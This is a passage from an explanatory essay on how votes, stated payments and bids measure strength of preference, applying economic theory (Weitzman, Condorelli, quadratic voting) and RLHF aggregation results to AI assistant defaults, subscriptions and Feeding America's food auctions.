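Equal incomes would remove only the difference in power, so Buchanan thought the popular comparison of dollars to votes hid more than it explained. He defined freedom narrowly, as the absence of coercion, and so described poor buyers as having less power rather than less freedom. He judged that markets leave individuals freer in this sense and make them choose more carefully, though the outcome need not be more rational for society. He allowed that voting might do more to bring out people's concern for the general interest.

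Votes fail to record intensity mainly because they are free and indivisible. Quadratic voting, in which each extra vote costs more than the last, is designed to address this. Buchanan's fourth difference also suggests a way to resolve the 60–40 conflict. If users can each choose a version, all 100 get what they want and the total value is 220, more than either default would produce. The conflict remains for users who never change the settings.

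According to a summary of Robert Dahl's 1956 book *Preface to Democratic Theory*, the American political scientist considered an apathetic majority facing a minority with strong preferences, and asked whether the US constitution protects the minority, as people often say it does. He concluded that neither judicial review nor equal representation of the states in the Senate solves the problem. Equal seats give extra weight to people in small states whether or not they care more than anyone else. Dahl also described two equal groups with strong and opposing beliefs, as before the American Civil War. Measuring intensity wouldn't help much there, because both sides feel strongly.

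### Why voters don't do their homework

The 60–40 example assumes that users know what they want. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs argued that voters have little reason to find out, an idea now called *rational ignorance*. Suppose the right default is worth $50 a year to the novelist, and she has one chance in 10,000 of casting the deciding vote. Voting correctly is then worth half a cent to her, too little to justify the hour it might take to try both versions on a chapter. If she were choosing a version for herself, the same hour would help her get the whole $50.

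Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky argued in *Democracy and Decision* (1993) that a voter who hardly affects the result can still enjoy taking a side, whoever wins. They called this *expressive voting*. A user who likes to think of himself as thick-skinned can vote for blunt criticism at almost no risk that his vote will bring it about, and may then pay for the gentle version. If many users do this, the vote will misrepresent which version they would enjoy using more, as well as how strongly they prefer it. He may also sincerely believe that honest criticism is better for other users as well as himself.

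### Asking people what they would pay

If ballots don't measure intensity, the company could ask users to state it as a number. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) tried this with AI answers in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. They collected more than 25,000 judgments from five people, who compared pairs of answers and stated how much they would pay to have the better one instead of the worse.

Almost everyone will choose an answer without a spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and almost everyone will choose correct medical advice over dangerous advice, so a tally of choices makes the two improvements look equally important. Labelers were therefore asked to state amounts, which can show the difference. One labeler gave 6.34 for replacing an error code with an explanation of data structures, but another pair, where both answers correctly explained the term "nuclear family", got only 0.13.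 Labelers reported that giving amounts took 6–10% longer than just choosing.

Whitfill and Slocum then trained one model on the amounts and another on plain choices, and tested how well each predicted amounts left out of the training data. The model trained on amounts had a squared error about 56% lower, so the amounts were more than noise. But the test only compared stated amounts with other stated amounts, and no money changed hands.

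*Hypothetical bias* is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they do pay. James Murphy and colleagues (2005) gathered 28 studies that measured both in the same way. In the median comparison, people said they would pay 1.35 times what they actually paid, though the ratio was far higher in some studies. Jonas Schmidt and Tammo Bijmolt (2020) pooled 77 studies of consumer goods and found an average overstatement of 21%.

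An overstatement of that size doesn't change the result if everyone shares it. If all 100 users say they would pay 1.35 times what they really would, the totals become 216 and 81, and blunt criticism still wins by the same ratio. The result could reverse only if one group exaggerated more than the other. If the forty answered accurately, the sixty would have to report more than 2.67 times what they would really pay. That is well above the typical gap, but typical participants in these studies weren't trying to win anything. Users who knew that the company would add up their answers and pick one default for everybody would have good reason to write 10 instead of 1.

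Whitfill and Slocum suggest a common safeguard, which is to divide each labeler's figures by their standard deviation so that people who use large numbers don't dominate. But a person may use large numbers because she cares more about everything, and the division removes that difference too. This suits their purpose, which is to learn which improvements matter most to a developer, though it would not suit a company trying to learn which users care most.

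### How AI training counts votes

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from an AI model, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. The developers then adjust the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, while limiting how far its behavior changes.

A comparison records which answer somebody preferred, but not by how much. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when developers pool comparisons from people who disagree. They proved that the reward model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, named after a voting rule associated with the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another answer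 from the pool. (The proof assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to give every answer its own score.)

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The majority gains a little, while poorer students may never learn how they could afford college. Mentioning the grant would give a higher average benefit, but it has a lower Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method that uses only such comparisons can always rank answers by average benefit, however many comparisons it has.

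They warned that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous", and did not conclude that developers should simply give strong feelings more weight. They also noted that a Borda count gives people a reason to misreport their preferences.

Halpern and colleagues describe the usual complaint that Borda's rule favors answers most people find acceptable over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Blunt criticism is one of those distinctive answers, so a company could train an assistant to be gentle in this way without ever deciding that gentleness was better for its users.

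### What hesitation gives away

Comparisons do carry some information about intensity, because people don't always choose the option they prefer. Someone who barely cares will often pick the other one. The standard description of this is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a user picks answer x over answer y is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))).

Here u(x) is how much the answer is worth to the user, on a scale from 0 to 1, and β measures how reliably choices follow preferences. People choose almost at random when β is near zero and almost always pick the answer they prefer when it is very large. *ResponseRank* (2025) suggests that RLHF works as well as it does partly because bigger differences in value push choice probabilities closer to 0 or 1, so how often people choose an answer partly reflects how strongly they prefer it.

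Dividing the 100 users' values by 4 puts them on this scale, so the sixty gain 0.25 from gentle criticism and the forty gain 1 from blunt criticism. If β is 4, each of the sixty picks the gentle answer 73% of the time, and each of the forty picks the blunt one 98% of the time. Gentle criticism then wins only 45% of comparisons, so the minority, with its stronger preference, prevails. If β is 16, people choose more consistently. The sixty pick the gentle answer 98% of the time, the forty almost never do, and gentle criticism wins 59% of comparisons.

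Developers who pool everyone's choices can't rely on this effect, because quite different populations can produce the same win rates. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, constructed a case that shows how much can go missing. With β at 4, it looks roughly like this:

1. Ten users out of 100 get a value of 1 from one particular answer and nothing from any other.
2. The other 90 get nothing from that answer, and about 0.054 from each of the rest.
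3. The ten nearly always pick their favorite, and the 90 pick against it slightly more often than not. The two effects cancel, so the favorite wins half its comparisons.
4. All the other answers also win half of their comparisons with one another, because every user values them equally.
5. The favorite is worth 10 units in total and each of the others about 4.8. But every pair is tied, so nothing in the win rates shows which answer is the valuable one.

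Gölz and colleagues call the size of such a loss *distortion*. It is the highest average value any policy could achieve divided by the average value the trained model achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost. Choosing the gentle default for the 100 users gives a ratio of 160 to 60, or 2.67.

If each user makes only one comparison, Gölz and colleagues proved, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

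(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This bound is about 2.1 when β is 4, 8 when β is 16, and roughly β/2 for large β. *Nash learning from human feedback*, an alternative to RLHF, achieves exactly this bound. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average. RLHF does worse. If developers let the model move as far from its original behavior as they like, RLHF's worst-case distortion for large β is at least about β and grows no faster than β squared. If they keep the model close to its original behavior, as is normal practice, the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

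*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), a reply that shares one author with the original paper, traces the exponential growth to cases where the answers people compared differ greatly from the ones the model tends to give before training. Without that mismatch, RLHF with a cap on its reward scores comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible distortion. But this minimum still grows in proportion to β, so better training can't make up for the information about intensity that the comparisons never contained.

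### Getting some of it back

People who compare AI answers for free usually make very few comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare the answers of two anonymous models, 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each, according to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026). With only one comparison per person, a population that doesn't care looks the same as one split between two passionate halves. Halpern and colleagues report work showing that two comparisons per person can be enough, under some conditions, to recover what kinds of users there are and how common each kind is.

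Response time may also help measure strength of preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a model from psychology in which a person's impressions add up, with some randomness, until they reach a threshold for one option. People with stronger preferences tend to reach it sooner. In the running example, the forty would choose blunt criticism quickly and the sixty would take longer to decide. Echenique and colleagues proved that choices and response times together reveal the average preference, even if each person answers anonymously and only once. Their method also worked on simulated data and on records of people choosing between payments at different dates.

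Nobody has yet shown that inferring strength of preference from response times works on comparisons of AI answers, since the standard datasets don't record those times. The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold for deciding, so a careless user who clicks quickly could appear to have a strong preference. Long answers also take time to read, so a developer would have to separate reading time from hesitation.

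Another approach is to serve different groups of users differently. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested a method that does this, using ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They reduced each person's ratings to one comparison, with no random mistakes, so the comparisons contained no direct information about intensity. For the worst-served group, the best single mix of coffees would have given 1.28 times as much value as the mix that ordinary Nash learning chose for everyone. When the method could take account of age, coffee expertise and other traits, that figure fell to 1.08.

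A ratio of 1.28 means a loss of about 22%, much milder than the worst cases in the theory. A preference for a coffee is perhaps closer to a preference for a tone of voice than to a need for financial aid. But the experiment treats the ratings as a true measure of value, so it has the same problem of deciding how much better a 5 is than a 4.

### What votes and surveys can still show

Real elections reflect strength of preference more than a simple count of preferences would. If voting takes some effort, people who care more are more likely to vote. Suppose 80% of the 40 users who want blunt criticism vote, but only 30% of the 60 who want gentle criticism do. Blunt criticism then wins by 32 votes to 18. Voluntary ratings may also come mostly from users with strong feelings, either delighted or furious. People who care can also campaign, and the 40 need to persuade only 11 of the 60 to have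 a majority.

The forty could also trade votes. Suppose the company holds a second ballot on whether replies should be short, and 11 of the gentle voters want short replies much more than they want gentle ones. The forty can promise to support short replies in exchange for 11 votes for bluntness, and both groups get what they care about most. The other 49 users may lose on both questions, so the trade doesn't guarantee a higher total.

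A written complaint shows that someone cared enough to write it and can give reasons, while a cancellation shows only that a user left. A complaint might explain that the assistant praised a chapter that an editor then rejected, which is the kind of dispersed knowledge that Hayek thought planners lacked. But whether people write depends on their spare time and confidence as well as how strongly they feel. A nurse on night shifts may want blunt criticism as badly as a retired teacher does but never have time to write to the company.

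Unlike sales figures, surveys can reach people who buy nothing, including users who left, people who never heard of the product and people who couldn't afford it. In the Pell Grant example, the students with the most at stake were a minority, and they were also poorer. They would lose a vote on what the chatbot should mention, and they might have little to spend on a better one. A survey that asked what they needed to know about paying for college could still reach them.

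## How much of what people will pay reflects wanting, and how much reflects money?

The poorer students in the Pell Grant example might want a better chatbot more than anyone else does and still offer less for it. Economists describe this problem using the *marginal utility of money*, which is how much one more dollar is worth to a person. It is usually higher for the poor than for the rich, because a poor person's next dollar may buy groceries while a rich person's goes into savings. Call it λ (the Greek letter lambda), and call the benefit a person would get from some good v. Paying w dollars means giving up other things worth about λ × w, so the most a person will pay is the amount at which this sacrifice equals the benefit:

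w = v / λ.

People may bid high because they would benefit a lot or because a dollar means little to them. Suppose the company asks its 100 users for bids instead of votes. The 60 who prefer gentle criticism offer $1 each and the 40 who prefer blunt criticism offer $4 each, so bluntness wins by $160 to $60. If a dollar means the same to everyone, each of the 40 cares four times as much as each of the 60, and blunt criticism is the better default. But the 40 might be well-paid lawyers to whom a dollar means only a quarter as much as it does to the others. Then all 100 users would benefit equally from getting their way, and gentle criticism would be better by 60 to 40. The company couldn't distinguish these cases from the bids alone.

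The answer changes if a dollar is worth less than three-eighths as much to the forty people as to the sixty. Economists often assume that the marginal utility of money is inversely proportional to income. On that assumption, the answer would change if the forty each earned $150,000 and the sixty each earned $40,000.

This difficulty disappears when the company compares one person's bids with each other. If the novelist would pay $50 a month for harsh notes and $10 for faster replies, the ratio of the benefits is (50 × λ) / (10 × λ), or 5, whatever λ is. She wants harsh notes five times as much as faster replies, whether she is rich or poor, provided the sums are too small to noticeably change what a dollar is worth to her. So bids are a good guide to which improvement would help a particular user most.

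Bids can also be used to compare groups. If the forty and the sixty have the same mix of incomes, and people's incomes are unrelated to how much they care about tone, the differences in λ average out and the ratio of the average bids matches the ratio of the average benefits. The company needs to know whether the users who want bluntness are richer than the ones who don't, but not what a dollar is worth to each user.

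### Prices against equal shares

Weitzman (1977), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity*, compared selling a scarce good with giving everyone an equal ration, and worked out how unequal incomes must be before the ration works better. Defenders of prices say that a ration wastes goods on people who hardly want them, while defenders of rationing say that people with more money get more when goods are sold. Weitzman thought both were right, and built a small model to weigh the two effects. He had in mind goods such as medical care, legal aid and education, which many people think should go to those who need them most.

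The model can describe an AI company with too little computing power for everyone to use its assistant as much as they like.

1. At a price of p per unit of usage, a user buys x = A − Bλp + ε units. A and B are constants, and B measures how strongly purchases respond to the price. The letter ε (epsilon) stands for how much more or less than average the user needs. The price appears as λp because that is what paying it costs the user in other benefits.
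2. Weitzman chose the scales so that ε averages 0 and λ averages 1. The average purchase is then A − Bp, and the price settles where this equals the supply per person.
3. The ideal amount for each user is the supply per person plus ε. Users would buy exactly this much if they all had the same income.
4. An equal ration misses the ideal by ε. Weitzman measured the loss as the average squared error, which for rationing is V[ε], the variance of need.
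5. The market misses the ideal by Bp(1 − λ). Need has dropped out of this expression, because the market responds to it fully, so the only errors come from differences in what money is worth. The average squared error is B²p²V[λ].

Prices therefore do better than rationing when V[ε] is larger than B²p²V[λ]. Needs must vary widely, or incomes must be fairly equal.

Nobody can observe λ, but Weitzman also stated the result in measurable terms. He defined need as how much a person buys compared with others on the same income, so V[ε] is the variance of purchases among people with equal incomes. The variance of everyone's purchases, σ², is V[ε] + B²p²V[λ]. Prices do better when 2V[ε] is larger than σ², that is, when the variance among people with the same income is more than half of the total.

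Suppose A is 16, B is 1 and the company can supply an average of 10 units per user, so the price is 6. Half of the users need 4 units more than average and half need 4 less. Half of each group is rich and half is poor. With mild inequality, λ is 0.5 for the rich and 1.5 for the poor. With severe inequality, it is 0.2 and 1.8.

| User | Ideal | Equal ration | Market, mild inequality | Market, severe inequality |
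|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, high need | 14 | 10 | 17 | 18.8 |
| Rich, low need | 6 | 10 | 9 | 10.8 |
| Poor, high need | 14 | 10 | 11 | 9.2 |
| Poor, low need | 6 | 10 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Average squared error | 0 | 16 | 9 | 23.04 |

With mild inequality, the market does better than the ration, with a loss of 9 compared with 16. The rich get 3 units too many and the poor 3 too few, but within each income group, people who need more get more. With severe inequality, the market's loss rises to 23.04 while the ration's stays at 16, and a rich user with little need gets more than a poor user with great need.

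Scarcity also matters, because a higher price gives differences in income more influence over what people buy. If the company could supply only 8 units per user, the price would rise to 8, and even with mild inequality the market would do no better than the ration.

### What the model leaves out

Weitzman assumed that need and income are unrelated. If, under severe inequality, all of the poor users had high needs and all of the rich users had low needs, the rich would buy 10.8 units each and the poor 9.2. An analyst who saw only the sales might conclude that everyone needs the assistant about equally, even though each poor user needs 8 units more than each rich one. Comparing people with the same income would not reveal the mistake, because everyone within each group buys the same amount.

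The model also ignores what happens to the money buyers pay, which Weitzman warned "might just be the most relevant consideration of all". He noted that it could help flood victims or end up in an oil billionaire's bank account. In *Queues, Rations, and Market* (1987), Raaj Kumar Sah argued that a model must account for sellers' profits because they affect how well off people are, how much they consume and even the market price. He compared four ways of distributing a scarce good. For the poor, who in his model own no shares in the firms that sell it, tradable rations are best, followed by non-tradable rations, queues and finally an ordinary market. The rich generally do best in the ordinary market, because they own the firms.

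Tradable rations have a market price too, but everyone starts with an equal claim on the good. A poor person who wants less than a full ration can sell the rest for cash. The US food bank network Feeding America instead lets food banks bid for donations with tokens that money can't buy. So how well a price serves the poor may depend on what people start with.

Weitzman accepted that people who trade rations voluntarily are better off, but noted that the good may still fail to reach those who need it most. A student with a thesis due might sell her AI ration to pay the rent. That would be a failure if the ration was meant to get writing help to people who need it, but not if it was meant to make poor students better off by their own judgment. Weitzman admitted that his approach overrides consumers' choices, and he defended it only for goods that society singles out. Information about paying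 for college might be one of them, but feedback on a hobbyist's short stories probably isn't.

### When a high bid is a sign of need

Weitzman considered only two schemes, but Condorelli (2013), in *Market and non-market mechanisms for the optimal allocation of scarce resources*, searched for the best scheme of any kind. An organizer wants to give some identical objects to people with a particular trait, such as a high benefit from having one. The organizer can't observe the trait directly but can learn what people are willing to pay. In one version, willingness to pay is the benefit divided by 1 + r, where r stands for how costly money is to the person, so 1 + r plays the role of λ in v/λ.

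The best scheme depends on whether people who would pay more tend to have more of the trait. If they do, the organizer should sell the objects, even if revenue is not a goal. If people with more of the trait would pay less, the organizer faces an awkward problem, which a small example shows.

Two students would each get a benefit of 8 from an hour with an AI assistant before a deadline, and two lawyers would each get 4. With λ at 2 for the students and 0.5 for the lawyers, the students will pay up to $4 and the lawyers up to $8. If the organizer sells the only two hours available, the lawyers will get both. The organizer would rather give the hours to the low bidders, but then the lawyers would bid low too. No scheme can make people worse off for being willing to pay more, because they can always act as if they would pay less. The organizer therefore does best to ignore the bids and either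 hold a lottery or use a priority list based on something visible, such as being a student. Either way, the organizer must ban resale, or the lawyers will buy the hours from the students.

Condorelli gives the example of flu vaccine. A dose does the most good when it goes to someone who meets many people at work, but willingness to pay rises with income, and people with higher incomes probably meet fewer people at work. A lottery or a priority list is then likely to do better than a sale. For some goods, a mix of sale and lottery works best. If willingness to pay reflects need only among the higher bidders, the organizer can sell to them and give away the rest by lottery. If it reflects need only among the lower bidders, the organizer can cap the price and draw lots among everyone who offers the maximum.

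Condorelli argues that opponents of markets in medicine would have to show that willingness to pay is a poor sign of whatever they are aiming at, which is a question of fact. Pointing out that medicine has aims other than profit or satisfying consumers isn't enough. He also prefers to speak of willingness rather than ability to pay. The two differ, he says, only when a person values something at more than all the money they could raise by selling or borrowing, which he thinks is rare. On that view, a lack of money mostly shows up as a high λ, and the person could pay but would have to give up too much.

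### Houses and movie tickets

How much a bid reveals about a person's circumstances depends on the good. Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers (2023), in *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms*, imagine two people bidding for a house in an attractive neighborhood, one willing to pay $500,000 and the other $50,000. They may have different tastes, but the second is probably also poorer. But if one person would pay $10 for a movie ticket and another only $1, the most likely explanation is that the first wants to see the movie more.

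Akbarpour and colleagues model an organizer who can see some facts about each person, such as an income bracket, but not what the person is willing to pay. People reveal that only through their choices at the prices offered. The organizer wants to weight people's gains by how valuable another dollar is to each of them, but can only estimate this from the visible facts and those choices. Akbarpour and colleagues find two reasons to depart from market prices.

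One case for charging less than the market price arises when visible facts identify a group whose members need money more than average, but the organizer cannot practically give them cash. If everybody in the group wants the good, as with housing or basic health care, the organizer should give the lowest-quality units free to those who would pay least and sell the better units below the market price. If the organizer could give the group cash, it would never be best to give the good free to all of them.

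The other reason applies when low bids are strong evidence of hardship. An AI company could sell guaranteed access during busy hours at full price and also offer a cheaper plan that admits users by lottery. Users willing to pay a lot would choose the guarantee, so the cheaper plan would mostly serve those who aren't. Offering both plans is most likely to be worthwhile when the company can't observe users' incomes, the service is expensive and essential, and users don't differ much in how strongly they want it.

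Akbarpour and colleagues nevertheless conclude that market prices are best in many settings, perhaps most. Prices work better when bids depend mainly on taste, when visible facts already show who is in need, or when the revenue can do a lot of good elsewhere. The model takes existing inequality as given, and its organizer ignores any new inequality the scheme creates.

On this account, bids of $4 and $1 for a tone of voice look more like the bids for the movie ticket. Tone costs little, and people differ greatly in how they like to receive criticism, so a higher bid probably reflects a stronger wish. A $200-a-month subscription is more like the house. If the company learns about tone from its $200 subscribers' preferences, it is learning from a group selected partly by income.

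### Who pays for AI

Few people pay for AI themselves. About 3% of Bank of America's customer households did in 2026, and the median household among them was spending $20 as of February, according to Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026). CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* cites data from another bank, PNC, that put the share at about 2% of US households, many of them upper-income.

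The share of people who pay for AI services rises with income. Consumer Edge's *AI Goes Mainstream as Adoption Doubles Yet the Income Spread Widens* tracks purchases on US credit and debit cards. In the first quarter of 2026, about 5% of cardholders with incomes of $150,000 or more paid for at least one AI service, compared with 2.4% to 3.7% in the lower brackets. All of these shares had roughly doubled in a year, and the gap between the top and bottom brackets had widened from 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points. The data exclude subscriptions that employers pay for. If a company counted each subscription equally, it would on average give a person in the top bracket about twice the weight of a person in the bottom one.

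Use also varies with income, and so does the choice of assistant. Epoch AI, a research organization, and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed US adults in March and April 2026. About 80% of weekly users of Anthropic's Claude lived in households earning at least $100,000, compared with 60% of ChatGPT's weekly users, 37% of Meta AI's, and half of all US adults. The Claude figure is based on only 201 users, but the difference from Meta AI is far too large to be due to chance. If Anthropic and Meta each tuned their assistants to their own users, the assistants would reflect the preferences of quite different groups of people.

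None of this shows how much of the gap comes from money. Bank of America Institute suggests that poorer households have less money to spare, which concerns λ, and that people in well-paid industries such as finance encounter AI at work and may then want it at home, which concerns v. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026), which uses records of web browsing on home computers, finds that the share of households that have ever used ChatGPT also differs by income. ChatGPT has a free version, so the price of a subscription can't be the whole explanation. But those records miss anyone who uses ChatGPT only on a phone, which may make the gap look larger or smaller than it is.

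Weitzman's test needs only purchases and incomes, but it can't settle the question when so few people subscribe, because nearly all of the variation is then between buyers and non-buyers on the same income. If 2.4% of the poorer half of the population and 5% of the richer half subscribed, the difference between the halves would account for less than 1% of the variation in who subscribes, and the test would heavily favor prices. It would do so even if nobody in the poorer half subscribed, because the figure would still be under 3%. A useful test would need data on how much AI people buy when they pay by the unit.

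### More supply or fairer incomes

Defenders of prices have two good replies. One is that supply isn't fixed. A high price rewards whoever produces more, while a nearly free ration brings in little money for expansion. In the example of severe inequality, suppose that a price of 6 leads the company to add computing power until it can supply 12 units per user. The price falls to 4, and the poor user with high needs now buys 12.8 units, compared with 9.2 before and 10 under the original ration. The market's average squared error falls to 10.24, below the ration's 16. Weitzman acknowledged that supply might respond this way, and cited the economist James Tobin on how much that response matters when choosing between prices and quotas.

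This reply is stronger when supply can grow quickly. Computing power takes time to build, and in the meantime the high price determines who goes without. The reply also applies less well to a default tone. More computing power lets everyone use the assistant more, but each version still has only one default. High bids for bluntness could lead this company or a competitor to offer a second assistant for the people who want it.

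The other reply is that inequality is a problem of incomes, so governments should deal with it through taxes and transfers and leave prices alone. If λ were the same for everyone, bids would measure benefits. Weitzman granted that, under standard assumptions, prices combined with the right compensation can leave everyone at least as well off as any other allocation would, but he objected that the compensation is "practically never paid". Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021) start from the same difficulty in *Redistribution Through Markets*. They show that if buyers differ greatly in wealth and their behavior in the market reveals it, controlling the price and rationing the good can be better than letting the market set the price.

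Recent theory gives the second reply firmer support, but with conditions. *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues, 2025) considers a government that can design the best possible income tax. That government should leave the market for a good alone if differences in taste for the good don't affect what an extra dollar of disposable income is worth to people or how much weight society gives their welfare, and are unrelated to how much people can earn. The last condition is doubtful for AI if people in well-paid jobs have more use for it.

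An AI company can't tax anyone and has to choose its defaults while incomes are unequal. It can, for instance, charge lawyers $200 a month and spend some of the money on free access for students. In the terms of Akbarpour and colleagues, that would be a reason to put a high value on revenue and sell at market prices. But it would justify only what the company charges the lawyers, and the company could still give students an assistant that criticizes their essays in a way that suits them.

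## Can people bid for what they want without wealth counting?

A company may be able to have its users bid with an *artificial currency* instead of money. This consists of tokens that an organizer issues for bidding within one scheme and that money can't buy. The organizer decides how many tokens each bidder gets, so nobody can outbid a poorer person simply by being richer. Feeding America has distributed donated food this way since 2005, and economists have compared the results with those of its previous system.

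### A warehouse full of potatoes

Manufacturers and distributors give truckloads of food to Feeding America, which passes it on to about 210 regional food banks. The food banks supply local pantries and soup kitchens. Canice Prendergast, an economist on the committee that redesigned the process, describes the old method in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017).

Headquarters kept a queue that ranked food banks by how much food they had received relative to their need, which it estimated mainly from the number of poor people in each area. When a load came in, headquarters called the food bank at the top of the queue, which had four to six hours to accept. A food bank that refused the load still lost its turn.

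Measured by weight, the queue distributed food as headquarters wanted. A food bank with 1% more need received 1.01% more food. But the queue counted a pound of potato chips the same as a pound of peanut butter, as Prendergast (2016) notes in a draft of another paper, *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*. The food banks also got about three-quarters of their supplies from other donors, and headquarters knew little about what they already had. It offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank, which had a warehouse full of them. It could send milk to a food bank whose refrigerators were full that week, and the milk would probably spoil. A poverty statistic could not convey these facts about time and place, which are the kind Hayek had in mind.

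Feeding America could have learned what food banks wanted by selling them the food for dollars. It decided against this because each food bank's budget would then have depended on its fundraising, and those in the poorest areas might have raised the least. Some food bank directors disliked markets of any kind. John Arnold, a committee member who ran a food bank in western Michigan, told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." He later became one of the most enthusiastic users of the auctions the committee designed, which Feeding America calls the Choice System.

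### How the auctions work

1. Headquarters gave each food bank an initial budget of *shares* in proportion to its need. Shares are useless outside the auctions, and nobody can exchange them for dollars.
2. Every weekday, headquarters lists truckloads online, about 50 of them a day when Prendergast described the system. Food banks submit sealed bids by noon or 4 p.m., and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. In an open auction, a large food bank could have assigned somebody to watch the screen and outbid small ones at the last second.
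3. At midnight, headquarters returns the day's spent shares to all the food banks in proportion to need. If they spent 10,000 shares, a food bank with 2% of the total need gets 200 back, whether or not it bought anything.
4. Food banks with less than the median need, which tend to be small, can borrow shares without interest to bid for an expensive load. They repay the loan with at least half of the shares they receive each night.
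5. Bids can be negative, down to −2,000 shares. A food bank that wins with a bid of −500 gains 500 shares for taking away a load that nobody wanted more. Under the queue, headquarters had to twist arms to get such loads moved.

Food banks can also bid jointly for a truckload too big for one of them, or sell their own surplus for shares. An appeals committee could give extra shares to a food bank with unusual needs, but nobody had asked it to by the time Prendergast wrote.

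Between 2005 and 2011, one pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce. Estimates in Prendergast's 2016 draft were higher, at 116 pounds of produce for one pound of pasta and 143 for one pound of cereal. Food banks already got so much produce from other donors that another truckload did little good, whereas they never had enough cereal or pasta. The price gap therefore doesn't mean that hungry people hardly value vegetables.

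Once food banks could choose their food, they chose very different mixes. A quarter of them took less than half as many pounds as they would have received under the queue, and another quarter took twice as many. Prendergast couldn't see food banks' stocks, so he labels them "food poor" if they bought cheaper food than average. These food banks got 66% more of the cheap food and 10% more of the expensive food than under the queue. They got more of both because food banks with plenty of food didn't spend all their shares, which kept prices down. In the published version of *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, Prendergast (2022) estimated that moving food to where it was more useful raised its value by 21%, or $115 million a year.

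The supply of food grew too. Feeding America had allocated 200 to 220 million pounds a year before the change. The auctions moved 192 million pounds in their first seven months, compared with about 140 million in the same part of an ordinary year, and handled 350 to 370 million a year from 2006 to 2011. Headquarters could now accept donations it might once have refused for fear of not placing them in time, and food banks sold about 12 million pounds of their own surplus each year. The timing suggests that the auctions caused the increase, but Hurricane Katrina struck within two months of the launch and may also have prompted donations. Katrina can't easily explain why supply stayed high for years.

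### How much of the gain came from bidding?

Altmann, in *Choice by Design*, estimated what the auctions achieved with a given supply of food, using winning and losing bids from 26,617 auctions held between January 2014 and October 2017. He couldn't observe food banks' stocks, so he inferred them from the bids. For example, a food bank that has just won a load of cereal becomes less likely to bid for more over the next few days, even when the price is close to zero. Altmann then simulated how the old queue would have distributed the same food.

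He found that the auctions raised welfare by the same amount as a 32.7% increase in food would have, or a 27% increase if he gave no extra weight to needier areas. On average, 87.9% of food banks were better off, and none was worse off by a statistically significant margin. In the simulated queue, food banks were about three times as willing to accept any given load because they didn't know when the next offer would come, so they took food that others could have used better.

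Altmann then changed the queue into the Choice System one feature at a time, to see how much each contributed to the gain:

- Headquarters had time to offer each load to only about ten food banks. Giving all of them a chance at it accounted for 16% of the gain.
- Auctioning the loads one after another, so that each went to the food bank that would give up the most for it, accounted for 36%. Altmann attributes this part to food banks' ability to signal the intensity of their preferences.
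- Auctioning the day's loads in batches accounted for 48%. A food bank that sees rice and pasta listed together can bid for the one it needs, but if the rice comes up first, it may fill its storeroom an hour before the pasta appears.

The estimates are too imprecise to show that batching mattered more than bidding. The bidding step added an estimated 4 to 66 tons of food a day, and the batching step 16 to 83. Altmann also couldn't compute what batching would achieve without bids, so a queue that offered many loads at once might have captured some of that 48%. The estimated total gain also depends a lot on the details of the model; an earlier draft by Altmann put it at 17.1%.

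Altmann adds up gains measured in shares, so he has to assume that a share is worth the same to every food bank. Budgets based on need don't guarantee this. A food bank with full shelves has less use for its shares, so it might bid high for cereal that would do no more good there than anywhere else. Prendergast's 2016 model avoids the problem by assuming that an extra pound of the most popular foods is equally valuable everywhere, because no food bank ever has enough of them for all its clients. Any food bank can spend a share on cereal, so a share is then worth the same to all of them. The assumption seems roughly right for cereal, and it is much easier to believe than the claim that a dollar is worth the same to a lawyer and a student.

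Individual auctions can still go to the bidder with more shares to spend. During the government shutdown of 2025, a food bank in Missouri badly wanted a truckload of baby formula, according to KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks*. A food bank in New York won it for 40,000 shares, more than the Missouri food bank had. Food banks that serve more people get more shares, and those that save have more to bid, so the result doesn't show that families in New York needed formula more than families in Missouri did.

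Prendergast thinks the system works partly because over a million pounds of food arrive every day and the same food banks keep bidding for years. A food bank that sees nothing it wants today can save its shares. The members also have a common purpose and have agreed on how to measure need. Feeding America is an economy in Hayek's strict sense, because it has a ranking of ends, which he thought a market as a whole could never have.

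### Quadratic voting

A truckload goes to one food bank, but a default tone applies to every user who never changes the settings. If the company auctioned the default like a truckload, one wealthy enthusiast could choose it for all of them. *Quadratic voting* is a form of bidding for shared decisions in which people can buy as many votes as they like, but n votes cost n² dollars. One vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9. The option with more votes wins.

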